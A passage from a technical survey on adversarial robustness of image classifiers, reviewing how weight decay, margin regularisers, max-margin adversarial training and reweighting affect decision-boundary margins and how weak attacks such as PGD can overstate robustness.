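Many networks contain layers whose output does not depend on the length of their weights, because they use batch normalisation. This takes each unit's input, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images, and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights that feed the unit doubles the input, the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged. Weight decay on those weights therefore can't act as a temperature. It can still affect training, because a gradient step turns a short weight vector further than a long one.

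In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested both techniques on a network with two hidden layers, only one of which they normalised. They enlarged MNIST images to 56 by 56 pixels, scaled brightness to unit variance, and attacked the images with 100 gradient steps, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
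|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| No | 0.01 | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Yes | None | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| Yes | 0.01 | 96.2% | 66.2% |

Weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 points without batch normalisation and by 58 points with it. The second gain is consistent with the argument about normalised layers, because the unnormalised layers could still change the scale of the logits. Galloway and colleagues note that the scaling effect persists, though more weakly, in networks that normalise only some layers.

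They also found that weight decay removed the effect of image size. Without weight decay or batch normalisation, accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% on images 28 pixels wide to 47.6% on images 84 pixels wide. With weight decay penalties chosen separately for each size, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels. As in Tanay and Griffin's test with SVMs, the larger images contained no additional detail.

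The benefit was smaller in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) compared four normalisation methods with and without weight decay. The weight norms kept growing without decay and levelled off early with it, but decay raised accuracy in the robustness tests only a little.

Theory gives a reason not to rely on weight norms in such networks. Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change with its input, can grow exponentially with depth in networks with normalisation layers, even when no weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Without normalisation, stacking such matrices could not amplify a perturbation. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a trained network may be much less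 sensitive.

### Larger margins with lower robust accuracy

Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, measured margins as well as accuracy. Their starting point was that once a network classifies an image correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy by multiplying its logits, which leaves the boundary where it was. They measured the effective margin, which is the linearised distance to the closest competing class:

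smallest value over j ≠ y of (s_y(x) − s_j(x))/‖∇s_y(x) − ∇s_j(x)‖,

where y is the correct class. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several levels of weight decay. They then attacked them with PGD in the maximum norm, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Data and training | Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average margin | Margin × accuracy |
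|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 4.7% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.001 | 98.4% | 24.4% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.01 | 96.5% | 48.4% | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.1 | 77.9% | 34.1% | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0001 | 83.0% | 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.001 | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.01 | 55.8% | 4.2% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
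| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.0001 | 63.6% | 32.6% | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.001 | 60.3% | 32.5% | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.01 | 34.7% | 23.0% | 1.22 | 0.42 |

On MNIST, margins and robust accuracy both rose as weight decay increased to 0.01, then fell. In the standard CIFAR-10 networks, a hundredfold increase in weight decay nearly doubled the average margin but lowered ordinary accuracy by 27 points, and accuracy under attack reached only 4.2%. A change of 0.031 in each of an image's 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so margins that average 0.41 offer little protection.

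In the adversarially trained networks, the average margin rose while robust accuracy fell by almost ten points. This is possible because the averages cover only correctly classified images. Liu and Chan state this restriction for their plots, and it must also apply to their tables. The last network misclassifies 65% of images, and if their negative margins were included, the mean could not be 1.22 with the reported standard deviation of 1.04. As weight decay increases, the network classifies fewer images correctly, and the ones it still gets right are probably easier.

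The last column of the table corrects for this by multiplying the average margin by the accuracy, which counts every misclassified image as zero. The product estimates the area under the robust accuracy curve from linearised distances. For the adversarially trained networks, this area is almost the same at the two lower weight decay settings and much smaller at the highest, in line with their robust accuracy. The result is therefore evidence against averaging margins over correctly classified images only, but it does not show that larger margins on all images would make a network less robust.

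### Penalising the gradient directly

Liu and Chan argue that more weight decay sometimes fails to help because it treats all parameters alike and ignores how the network behaves around each image. Their alternative, effective margin regularisation, penalises the squared norm of every logit's gradient with respect to the input, averaged over the training images. In a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so this reduces to the usual penalty on ‖w‖². The new penalty is therefore a closer counterpart of the linear penalty than weight decay is.

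In the same experiments, the gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the standard MNIST network under attack to 87.6%, compared with 48.4% for the best result from weight decay alone. Its ordinary accuracy was 97.5%. On CIFAR-10 the penalty gave 16.4% accuracy under attack, about four times the best result from weight decay, but ordinary accuracy dropped to 69.8%. Adversarial training was better on both data sets. The penalised networks kept some weight decay, which Liu and Chan found necessary for good performance.

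Calculating a separate gradient for each class is slow, so for larger networks they penalised the gradient of a weighted average of the logits. They tested this with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 50.3% to 52.2% for an adversarially trained network, and from 52.2% to 52.7% for one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They had tuned the baselines' weight decay, so weak decay is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

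The ranking of the methods depended on the attack. A competing method, which normalises the network's features and last-layer weights, had 59.8% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 54.6% for the gradient penalty. Under AutoAttack, it had 51.9%, compared with 52.2% for the gradient penalty. PGD results alone can therefore be misleading for methods that change the scale of the logits.

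### Weight decay within adversarial training

Weight decay is more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it. Galloway and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with and without a weight decay of 0.001. Against PGD attacks, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for perturbations smaller than 16/255 in the maximum norm. The two accuracy curves crossed at about that size, where accuracy was only around 15%.

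*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found a similar benefit on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and then 0.0005 increased robust accuracy from 46.4% to 48.7% and then 52.2%. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 86%, so tuning weight decay for ordinary accuracy would not have identified the most robust setting.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, tried to choose the penalty automatically. Their method recalculates the strength of weight decay, λ, at every training step as

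λ = c·‖gradient of the loss with respect to the weights‖/‖weights‖,

with slight smoothing, so that the pull towards zero is always about c times as strong as the pull from the loss. With c = 0.022, it is about 2.2% as strong. The penalty is therefore large when the gradient is large and fades as the gradient shrinks.

They trained networks adversarially on six image data sets and compared the adaptive method with the best fixed λ they found for each data set. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack with perturbations of at most ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm.

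| Data set | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive | Ordinary, fixed | Ordinary, adaptive | Weight norm, fixed | Weight norm, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 50.0% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 35.6 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5% | 27.2% | 60.2% | 61.4% | 51.3 | 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.7% | 19.7% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 25.6 | 15.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 44.2% | 47.1% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 102.1 | 5.4 |
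| Fashion-MNIST | 78.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Flowers | 32.4% | 39.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% | 19.9 | 13.9 |

Robust accuracy improved on all six data sets, and ordinary accuracy on five. But the size of the gain depends on the rest of the training method. The fixed-decay networks in Liu and Chan's paper and *Bag of Tricks* reached 50% to 52% on CIFAR-10, as high as the adaptive network here, although they differed in design and training schedule. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues also tried ASAM, an optimiser that searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. With ASAM, raising the fixed λ from 0.0005 to 0.00281 increased robust accuracy from 22.6% to 26.4%, which is more than half of the improvement that the adaptive method achieved by reaching 29.5%.

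The adaptive method also seems to make optimisation easier. On four of the six data sets, its networks reached a lower value of the fixed-penalty objective than the networks trained to minimise that objective. On CIFAR-10 the value was 0.08 for the adaptive method and 0.58 for the fixed penalty, and the penalty on the weights made up 0.56 of the 0.58.

### Transfer and query attacks

More recent tests using attacks without access to the network's gradients show no consistent benefit from stronger weight decay. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) tested 18 values of weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01 against transfer attacks, which take perturbations that fool one network and use them on another, and query attacks, which rely only on the target network's outputs.

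| Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.00008 | 94% | 1% | 34% |
| 0.0005 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Accuracy under transfer attack was highest with very weak decay and close to zero over most of the range that gave the best ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under query attack changed little until decay was strong enough to harm ordinary accuracy. These results matter for systems that hide their weights, but they are weaker evidence about margins. A perturbation made on one network can fail on another because the networks differ, even if the target's decision boundary is close to the input.

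The AutoAttack comparisons of weight decay described above all use adversarially trained networks. For networks trained without adversarial examples, the evidence for larger margins comes mainly from linearised distances and PGD, both of which can overestimate robustness.

### Effects on margins and on overfitting

Weight decay could raise robust accuracy on new images by moving the decision boundary away from images in general, or by preventing the network from fitting its training images too closely. The first effect should appear on both training and test images, while the second should narrow the gap in robust accuracy between them.

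Liu and Chan's standard networks fit the first description. At every level of weight decay, the average margin on training images was within 0.02 of the average on test images, and both averages rose with weight decay until the MNIST network began to underfit. Tanay and Griffin's LeNet results are harder to interpret, because strong decay narrowed the gap between training and test error and also lengthened the adversarial perturbations.

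Overfitting is a bigger problem in adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on held-out images declines late in training while the loss on the perturbed training images continues to fall. Ghiasi and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 when the weight decay coefficient λ was small. Large values prevented it, but the networks then fitted even the training images poorly and ended with lower robust accuracy. The best fixed value, 0.00089, lay between these extremes and still allowed some overfitting.

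Ghiasi and colleagues found smaller weight norms in the networks they trained with adaptive weight decay, and they suggest that smaller norms might reduce robust overfitting. They report robust accuracy but not distances to the decision boundary, and the smaller norms don't show that the margins are larger. Their CIFAR-10 network was a WideResNet, a design that normally uses batch normalisation, so much of the difference in weight norm may have no effect on the logits.

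*Bag of Tricks* found signs of both effects. Its cross-section plots of the decision boundary show wider margins with a weight decay of 0.0005, and its training curves show that overfitting starts earlier when decay is weaker. The plots cover only a few directions around individual images, so they can't show how much each effect contributed.

*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) reports that margins could not distinguish between different degrees of overfitting in adversarial training. It proposes measuring boundary thickness instead, roughly the distance over which the network's probabilities move from one class to another. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks with a weight decay of 0.0005 had thicker boundaries than networks without decay, and were more robust to shifts in the data. But thickness also depends on the softmax temperature. Dividing all the logits by two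 thickens the boundary without moving it, so thicker boundaries under weight decay are not by themselves evidence of larger margins.

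## Experiments that train networks for larger margins

Weight decay changes a network's margins indirectly, by shrinking its weights. Several other training methods try to change them on purpose, either by rewarding distance from the boundary or by concentrating on the images closest to it. Most of these methods raised robust accuracy in tests by their inventors. Stronger attacks later reduced some of these gains, and one set of results is probably due to a failed attack.

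### Wu and Yu's regulariser

Wu and Yu train a network to minimise the sum of three terms:

cross-entropy − λ·(capped margin) + β·Σ‖WₗWₗᵀ − I‖².

The first term is the usual loss. The second rewards a larger margin on each correctly classified image, up to a cap τ. The third is an orthogonality penalty on each layer's weight matrix Wₗ, where I is the identity matrix.

The cap keeps a few easy images from dominating the average. Misclassified images get no reward, so only the cross-entropy pushes the network to correct errors. If the reward used absolute distances, moving a misclassified image deeper into the wrong class could increase it. If it used signed distances without a lower limit, one mislabelled image far from its class could affect the boundary as much as many ordinary images. Wu and Yu prove, for two classes, that adding the capped reward to a standard loss keeps it Fisher-consistent.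 This guarantee concerns accuracy rather than robustness and means that with unlimited data the loss still favours the more probable class for each input.

The margin in the second term is not a distance in input space, which would be too hard to compute. Wu and Yu treat everything before the last layer as a function Φ that turns an image into a list of features. The last layer is linear in these features, so its boundaries are hyperplanes in feature space. Their formula for the distance is the smallest value of (w_y − w_k)·Φ(x) over the wrong classes k, where w_y and w_k are weight vectors of length 1. (An exact distance would also divide by ‖w_y − w_k‖, which is √2 if the two vectors are at right angles.)

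The orthogonality penalty relates this distance to the margin in input space. When WWᵀ = I, the matrix W cannot lengthen any vector, and neither can a ReLU layer. If this holds for every layer in Φ, a perturbation of length r moves the features by at most r, so the distance in feature space is a lower bound on the margin in input space.

In practice, the layers lengthen perturbations. Wu and Yu acknowledge that the product of the layers' spectral norms grows with depth, and set τ to roughly the size of this product, from 5 for the shallowest networks to 50 for the deepest. A margin of τ in feature space then guarantees a distance on the order of 1 in input space. This guarantee is weaker for convolutional layers because the penalty applies to the flattened filters. A 3-by-3 filter uses each pixel in up to nine positions, so a layer can make a perturbation up to three times as long even if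 its flattened matrix lengthens nothing.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wu and Yu first checked whether networks show the same trade-off as logistic regression. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks for 200 epochs without the two extra terms and estimated the margins of 500 images at ten points during training. On CIFAR-10, the minimum margin rose and the average fell, even after the error rates had levelled off. The exception was the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average margin stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. Wu and Yu suggest that their estimates may be too inaccurate to show a trend within such a narrow range.

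They then trained the networks with only the orthogonality penalty and with both terms, and attacked them with 1,000 steps of Euclidean PGD. The table shows the MNIST results. Its third column is the approximate area under each robust accuracy curve up to size 2.0, calculated from the five accuracies they report.

| Network and training | Robust accuracy at 2.0 | Area up to 2.0 | Estimated average margin |
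|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard | 5.1% | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Fully connected, orthogonality penalty | 34.1% | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Fully connected, both terms | 38.4% | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional, standard | 87.5% | 1.84 | 1.01 |
| Convolutional, orthogonality penalty | 27.0% | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Convolutional, both terms | 97.3% | 1.96 | 1.40 |

The method works as intended on the fully connected networks. Robust accuracy at size 2.0 rises from 5% to 38%, while ordinary accuracy falls by about two points. The orthogonality penalty accounts for 0.56 of the 0.61 increase in average margin. On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone raises the fully connected network's average margin from 0.17 to 0.45, and adding the margin reward raises it to 0.54. Robust accuracy at size 0.4 rises from 10% to 33% with the penalty alone and to 36% with both.

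Larger logit margins do little for robustness without some control on how steeply the logits change. Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019), in *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until every training image had a logit margin of at least 50, and another until every margin was at least 150. They attacked both with perturbations generated on an ordinary network by the fast gradient sign method. Both had an accuracy of 10.1% under attack, compared with 6.0% for the ordinary network and 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by a little over a percentage point. Tripling the required logit margin therefore made no measurable difference under attack, as one would expect if the network met the requirement mainly by scaling up its logits.

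### Curves that are too flat

The results for the two convolutional networks with the highest robust accuracy are hard to believe. With both terms, accuracy is 97.9% at size 0.5 and 97.3% at size 2.0. If that were true, almost no image would have a margin between 0.5 and 2.0, and the average margin would be at least 0.973 × 2.0, or 1.95, but the estimated average is 1.40. For the standard network, 87.5% accuracy at size 2.0 implies an average of at least 1.75, but the estimate is 1.01. In the other four rows of the table, the area and the estimate are much closer.

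Other measurements also make the flat curves doubtful. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports an ordinary MNIST network whose accuracy fell from 87% at size 1.0 to 23% at 2.0. The middle half of its images had margins between 1.19 and 1.95, so many images failed within a fairly narrow range of sizes. Of the 24 networks the paper compares, most trained for robustness, the best kept 78% accuracy at 2.0. If the flat curves were correct, Wu and Yu's standard convolutional network, which had no defence, would be more robust than all of these.

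Wu and Yu's second set of experiments has the same problem. With both terms, LeNet keeps 93.1% accuracy at size 2.0, but a version of LeNet with fewer filters keeps only 8.8%. The two networks have nearly the same ordinary accuracy and face the same attack on the same data. The 84-point gap probably arose because the attack worked on the smaller network and failed on the larger one, although a smaller network could also be less robust.

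A failed attack produces a flat accuracy curve because it barely changes the image. Allowing a larger perturbation doesn't help if the search can't find a useful direction. A simple check is to keep increasing the perturbation size. A large enough perturbation can turn any digit into any other, so a working attack must eventually reduce accuracy to zero. Wu and Yu's MNIST tests stop at a perturbation size of 2.0.

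Wu and Yu's margin estimates can't settle the question. They rely on a theorem that the distance to the decision boundary is at least the logit margin divided by the fastest rate at which that margin changes near the image. A lower bound of 1.40 doesn't rule out a true average of 1.95 or more. The estimates aren't reliable lower bounds either, because Wu and Yu used the fastest rate found at 51,200 random points around each image. If the margin changes faster at a nearby point they didn't sample, the estimate is too high.

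These doubts affect the comparison with other defences. The table gives robust accuracy for LeNet on MNIST and for a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Deep defense, by Yan and colleagues, is an earlier method also designed to enlarge margins.

| Training | MNIST, 0.5 | MNIST, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 22.6% | 56.5% | 30.2% | 28.9% |
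| Deep defense | 97.6% | 79.4% | 69.0% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| Adversarial training | 97.5% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 54.4% | 47.0% |
| Both terms | 96.8% | 93.1% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

Adversarial training does slightly better than the new regulariser at the smallest perturbation sizes on both data sets. The regulariser does better only at larger sizes, where its curve flattens. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls 19 points between sizes 0.1 and 0.2 but only 1.3 between 0.3 and 0.4, so the attack may have stopped working on that network too.

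The adversarially trained MNIST network may also have been a weak baseline. Wu and Yu trained it with perturbations of up to 2.0, but used 40 steps of size 0.01, which could move an image by at most 0.4 from its starting point if each step had length 0.01. The regulariser has the clear advantage that training with it takes about as long as standard training, while adversarial training has to run an attack on every batch.

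The improvement in the fully connected networks is therefore the most reliable part of this evidence, because the attack and the estimate roughly agree there. Wu and Yu also compared their method with one by Croce and colleagues that enlarges the region around each image in which a ReLU network is linear. Wu and Yu's method did better at every size on both data sets, and these curves fall steadily. But Croce and colleagues designed their method to make robustness easier to prove, and testing with attacks doesn't measure that.

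### Why confident networks can defeat an attack

Cross-entropy is a poor guide for an attack when the network is very confident. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein write its gradient with respect to the image as

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pₖ∇zₖ,

where p_y and z_y are the probability and logit of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes k. If p_y is almost 1, every wrong class has a probability close to zero, and so does the whole gradient. With logits of 40, 2 and 0, the correct class has a probability within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, and a computer may round the gradient to zero. Dividing the logits by ten leaves the boundary in place but lowers the correct class's probability to about 96%, which gives the attack a usable gradient.

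Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.3% of unperturbed images correctly. An attack on its cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, because nearly all gradient entries were zero. The full AutoAttack combination reduced accuracy to 40.2%.

One of AutoAttack's components replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences:

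−(z_y − highest other logit)/(highest logit − third-highest logit).

For logits of 40, 2 and 0, the ratio is −38/40 = −0.95, and dividing all the logits by ten gives the same value. The attack changes the image to raise the ratio above zero, which happens only when the network misclassifies the image. As a second improvement, the attack sets its step size automatically, halving it when progress slows. AutoAttack also includes a method that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published defences without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in 48 cases, and by more than ten points in 13.

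Large logits could explain Wu and Yu's flat curves. Their regulariser increases the gap between the logits until the gap reaches τ, which was 10 for the convolutional network on MNIST and 40 for LeNet. At a gap of 40, the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. Their standard network also has a flat curve without the regulariser, but ordinary training makes logits grow too.

This explanation remains unconfirmed. Wu and Yu don't specify which loss their attack used or whether its steps had a fixed length, and Croce and Hein did not evaluate Wu and Yu's networks. Wu and Yu conclude that 1,000 iterations were enough because more hardly changed the results, but the same would happen if the attack were stuck. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations, because its loss often stops improving after a few.

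### Max-margin adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation size ε for every image, although some images are much closer to the decision boundary than others. Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training (MMA) instead uses each image's distance to the boundary. It increases the margin of each correctly classified image until the margin reaches a threshold d_max. Misclassified images contribute only an ordinary classification loss.

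The difficulty is that the margin has no formula that training could differentiate. Ding and colleagues get around this by considering the loss at the nearest boundary point. Let L be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so that L is zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. In one dimension, the margin d satisfies L(d, θ) = 0, where θ is a parameter of the network. Differentiating this equation gives

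change in d per unit of θ = −(∂L/∂θ)/(∂L/∂d).

Since L increases across the boundary, the denominator is positive, so any small change in θ that lowers L at the old boundary point also increases d. For example, if L = 2d − 2, the boundary is at d = 1, and lowering L by 0.2 moves it to d = 1.1. Ding and colleagues prove versions of this result for many dimensions and for ReLU networks.

For each image, a training step approximates the nearest point on the decision boundary by running PGD and then searching along the resulting direction for the place where the prediction changes. The step then trains the network to give that point the image's original label.

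When Ding and colleagues trained mostly on boundary points, the loss became so flat around each image that good perturbations were hard to find with PGD, which weakened the training. They therefore gave the unperturbed images a third of the total weight, which made the loss steeper.

The same analysis shows when training with a fixed ε can fail to increase an image's margin. Training lowers the worst loss within distance ε of the image, which pushes a loss contour away from the image. If ε is smaller than the margin, this contour lies inside the decision boundary, so pushing it outwards raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the contour lies beyond the boundary, and the boundary can move towards the image even while the loss at ε falls.

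Ding and colleagues saw this problem on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with a maximum-norm ε of 24/255 from the start produced a network with 11% accuracy on unperturbed images. When they increased ε gradually to the same value over 50 epochs, accuracy was 58% on unperturbed images and 41% under attacks of size 8/255. Because the gradual increase helped, the first training run must have missed a better solution. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, it wouldn't help, since a large enough ε makes zero weights the best solution.

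### Testing MMA with stronger attacks

MMA's advantage at the usual perturbation size of 8/255 disappeared with further testing. Ding and colleagues first attacked each network with PGD using its own gradients, then added perturbations made on the other networks in their study. Croce and Hein later tested the same three networks with AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | PGD and transferred attacks | AutoAttack |
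|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training, by Madry and colleagues | 44.7% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 52.9% | 53.1% |

(The AutoAttack result for TRADES is for a size of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.)

MMA goes from 5.5 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training to 2.6 points behind. The accuracy of the other two networks barely drops, so PGD overestimated MMA's margins much more than theirs. PGD was even more misleading for the original version of MMA, which put no extra weight on unperturbed images. Its accuracy fell from 53.7% under PGD to 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added the transferred attacks.

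They doubted that poor gradients were the cause, because a gradient-free attack on 100 test images didn't succeed on any where PGD had failed. But a single gradient-free attack can fail for other reasons. In Croce and Hein's tests, their gradient-free attack left the MMA network with 55.5% accuracy, while the attack on the logit ratio, aimed at each wrong class in turn, reduced it to 41.7%.

At the larger perturbation size of 16/255, Ding and colleagues report robust accuracy of 18.9% for MMA and 18.2% for TRADES, and they count robustness to large perturbations as an advantage of their method. But adding transferred attacks had already lowered MMA's result by 11 points, so its 0.7-point lead here is also too small to rely on without testing against a stronger attack.

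MMA's results in the Euclidean norm hold up much better under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.5 fell only from 66.2% in Ding and colleagues' original tests to 66.1%. An adversarially trained network with similar ordinary accuracy scored 65.6% in the original tests, so here MMA is about as good as adversarial training with a well-chosen fixed ε.

### Giving nearby images more weight

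Reweighting keeps the usual perturbation size but gives some images more influence on training. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that even very large networks may lack the capacity to fit all perturbed images well. Their method, GAIRAT, therefore gives more weight to images near the boundary, judging closeness by how hard each image is to attack. They report higher robustness than with standard adversarial training. MAIL, a related method, weights images by probabilistic margins, which compare the probability of the correct class with that of the most probable incorrect class.

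Giving a training point more weight doesn't necessarily move the boundary farther from it. For a point that a binary classifier gets right with a high score z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying this loss by ten gives about e^(−(z − 2.3)), so the point has the same influence as an unweighted point whose score is 2.3 lower. How far this moves the boundary depends on how steeply the score changes with the input. In an unpenalised linear classifier trained on separable data, any fixed set of positive weights eventually makes no difference to the boundary's direction, because the scores keep growing and a shift of 2.3 becomes negligible. GAIRAT's weights can have a more lasting effect because a network of limited capacity can't fit every image, and the weights influence which ones it fits. Scaling the logits changes probabilistic margins without moving the boundary, which is a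 further weakness of these margins as a measure of distance.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj and colleagues found that GAIRAT's apparent robustness depended partly on the scale of its logits. When they multiplied the logits by ten while creating each perturbation, then tested the perturbed images on the unchanged network, its robust accuracy fell noticeably.

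Multiplying the logits helps the attack here, although dividing them helped against Atzmon and colleagues' network, because cross-entropy can misdirect an attack when the gaps between logits are either very large or very small. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0.5, its closest rival 0.4, and eight other classes 0. Of the weight the gradient gives to the wrong classes, only 16% goes to the rival, and the rest is spread over classes that are much less likely to win. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the rival's share to 87%, so the attack concentrates on the rival. If reweighting leaves only small gaps between the logits, this would explain why the larger scale makes the attack stronger.

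*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with the logits scaled by factors of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Robust accuracy tended to fall as the factor increased for both GAIRAT and MAIL, but did not fall consistently for SOVR, the paper's own method. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, SOVR had the lowest accuracy under the scaled attack, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy further, so scaling the logits doesn't reveal the worst case. The paper suggests that earlier methods looked strong because their inventors had designed them to do well against PGD.

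### Near and distant images

The capped objectives reward an increase in an image's margin only while the margin is below the cap. Wu and Yu's second term gives the same reward for every small increase between zero and τ, measured in feature space. MMA is designed to do the same between zero and d_max in input space, but it trains on the cross-entropy at the boundary point, so the actual reward varies between images. Reweighting puts the most weight on the images nearest the boundary. None of these rewards applies directly to misclassified images, though reweighting can increase the weight of their ordinary adversarial loss.

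Ding and colleagues measured the resulting margins on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using an attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation. The table gives these margins as Euclidean distances. Misclassified images count as zero, so the mean estimates the area under the robust accuracy curve.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
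| Standard | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| MMA, d_max = 1.0 | 88.4% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| MMA, d_max = 2.0 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| MMA, d_max = 3.0 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |

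Adversarial training at ε = 2.5 gives the largest mean margin but the lowest accuracy. Compared with training at ε = 1.0, it moves images that are already far from the decision boundary even farther away, while the network misclassifies more of the others. Robustness to smaller attacks doesn't require this extra distance. Training at ε = 1.0 gives a mean margin that is 0.18 lower, but ordinary accuracy is almost 19 points higher and the median margin is slightly larger.

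MMA limits this effect without careful tuning. Its accuracy falls by 7 points when d_max rises from 1.0 to 3.0, while that of adversarial training falls by almost 19 when ε rises from 1.0 to 2.5. However, MMA with d_max = 2.0 and adversarial training with ε = 1.0 produce nearly identical margin distributions. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen fixed ε can achieve a similar balance between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10. MMA did better on MNIST, where its largest mean distance was 2.76 with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 2.54 and 96.8% for the best adversarially trained network.

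The difference between the methods is clearer on training images. Ding and colleagues followed 500 of them through training and found that 37.8% still had margins below 0.05 at the end of adversarial training with ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% for MMA with d_max = 3.0. Adversarial training had also pushed some images' margins above 2.5, but MMA moved more of the difficult images away from the boundary.

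Recent measurements confirm that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary along up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary was further away and flatter in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy. They chose only images that the networks classified correctly, which leaves out the images that adversarial training with a large ε causes networks to misclassify.

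## Measurements of margins in trained and certified networks

Computing the exact distance from an image to a network's decision boundary is too slow for large networks, so published margins are estimates or bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance, and Ding and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10. Other methods give lower bounds. A third approach uses the logit margin instead of distance, because it is available with every prediction.

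### Upper bounds from attacks

More attacks can lower the upper bound on an image's margin but never raise it, so a careful experimenter runs several and keeps the shortest successful perturbation for each image.

The error is probably largest for images far from the boundary. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) used the fast gradient sign method to find boundary points. In networks trained well past their best test loss, points far from the boundary often had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. Average margins are especially sensitive to such failures because the most distant images contribute most to the average.

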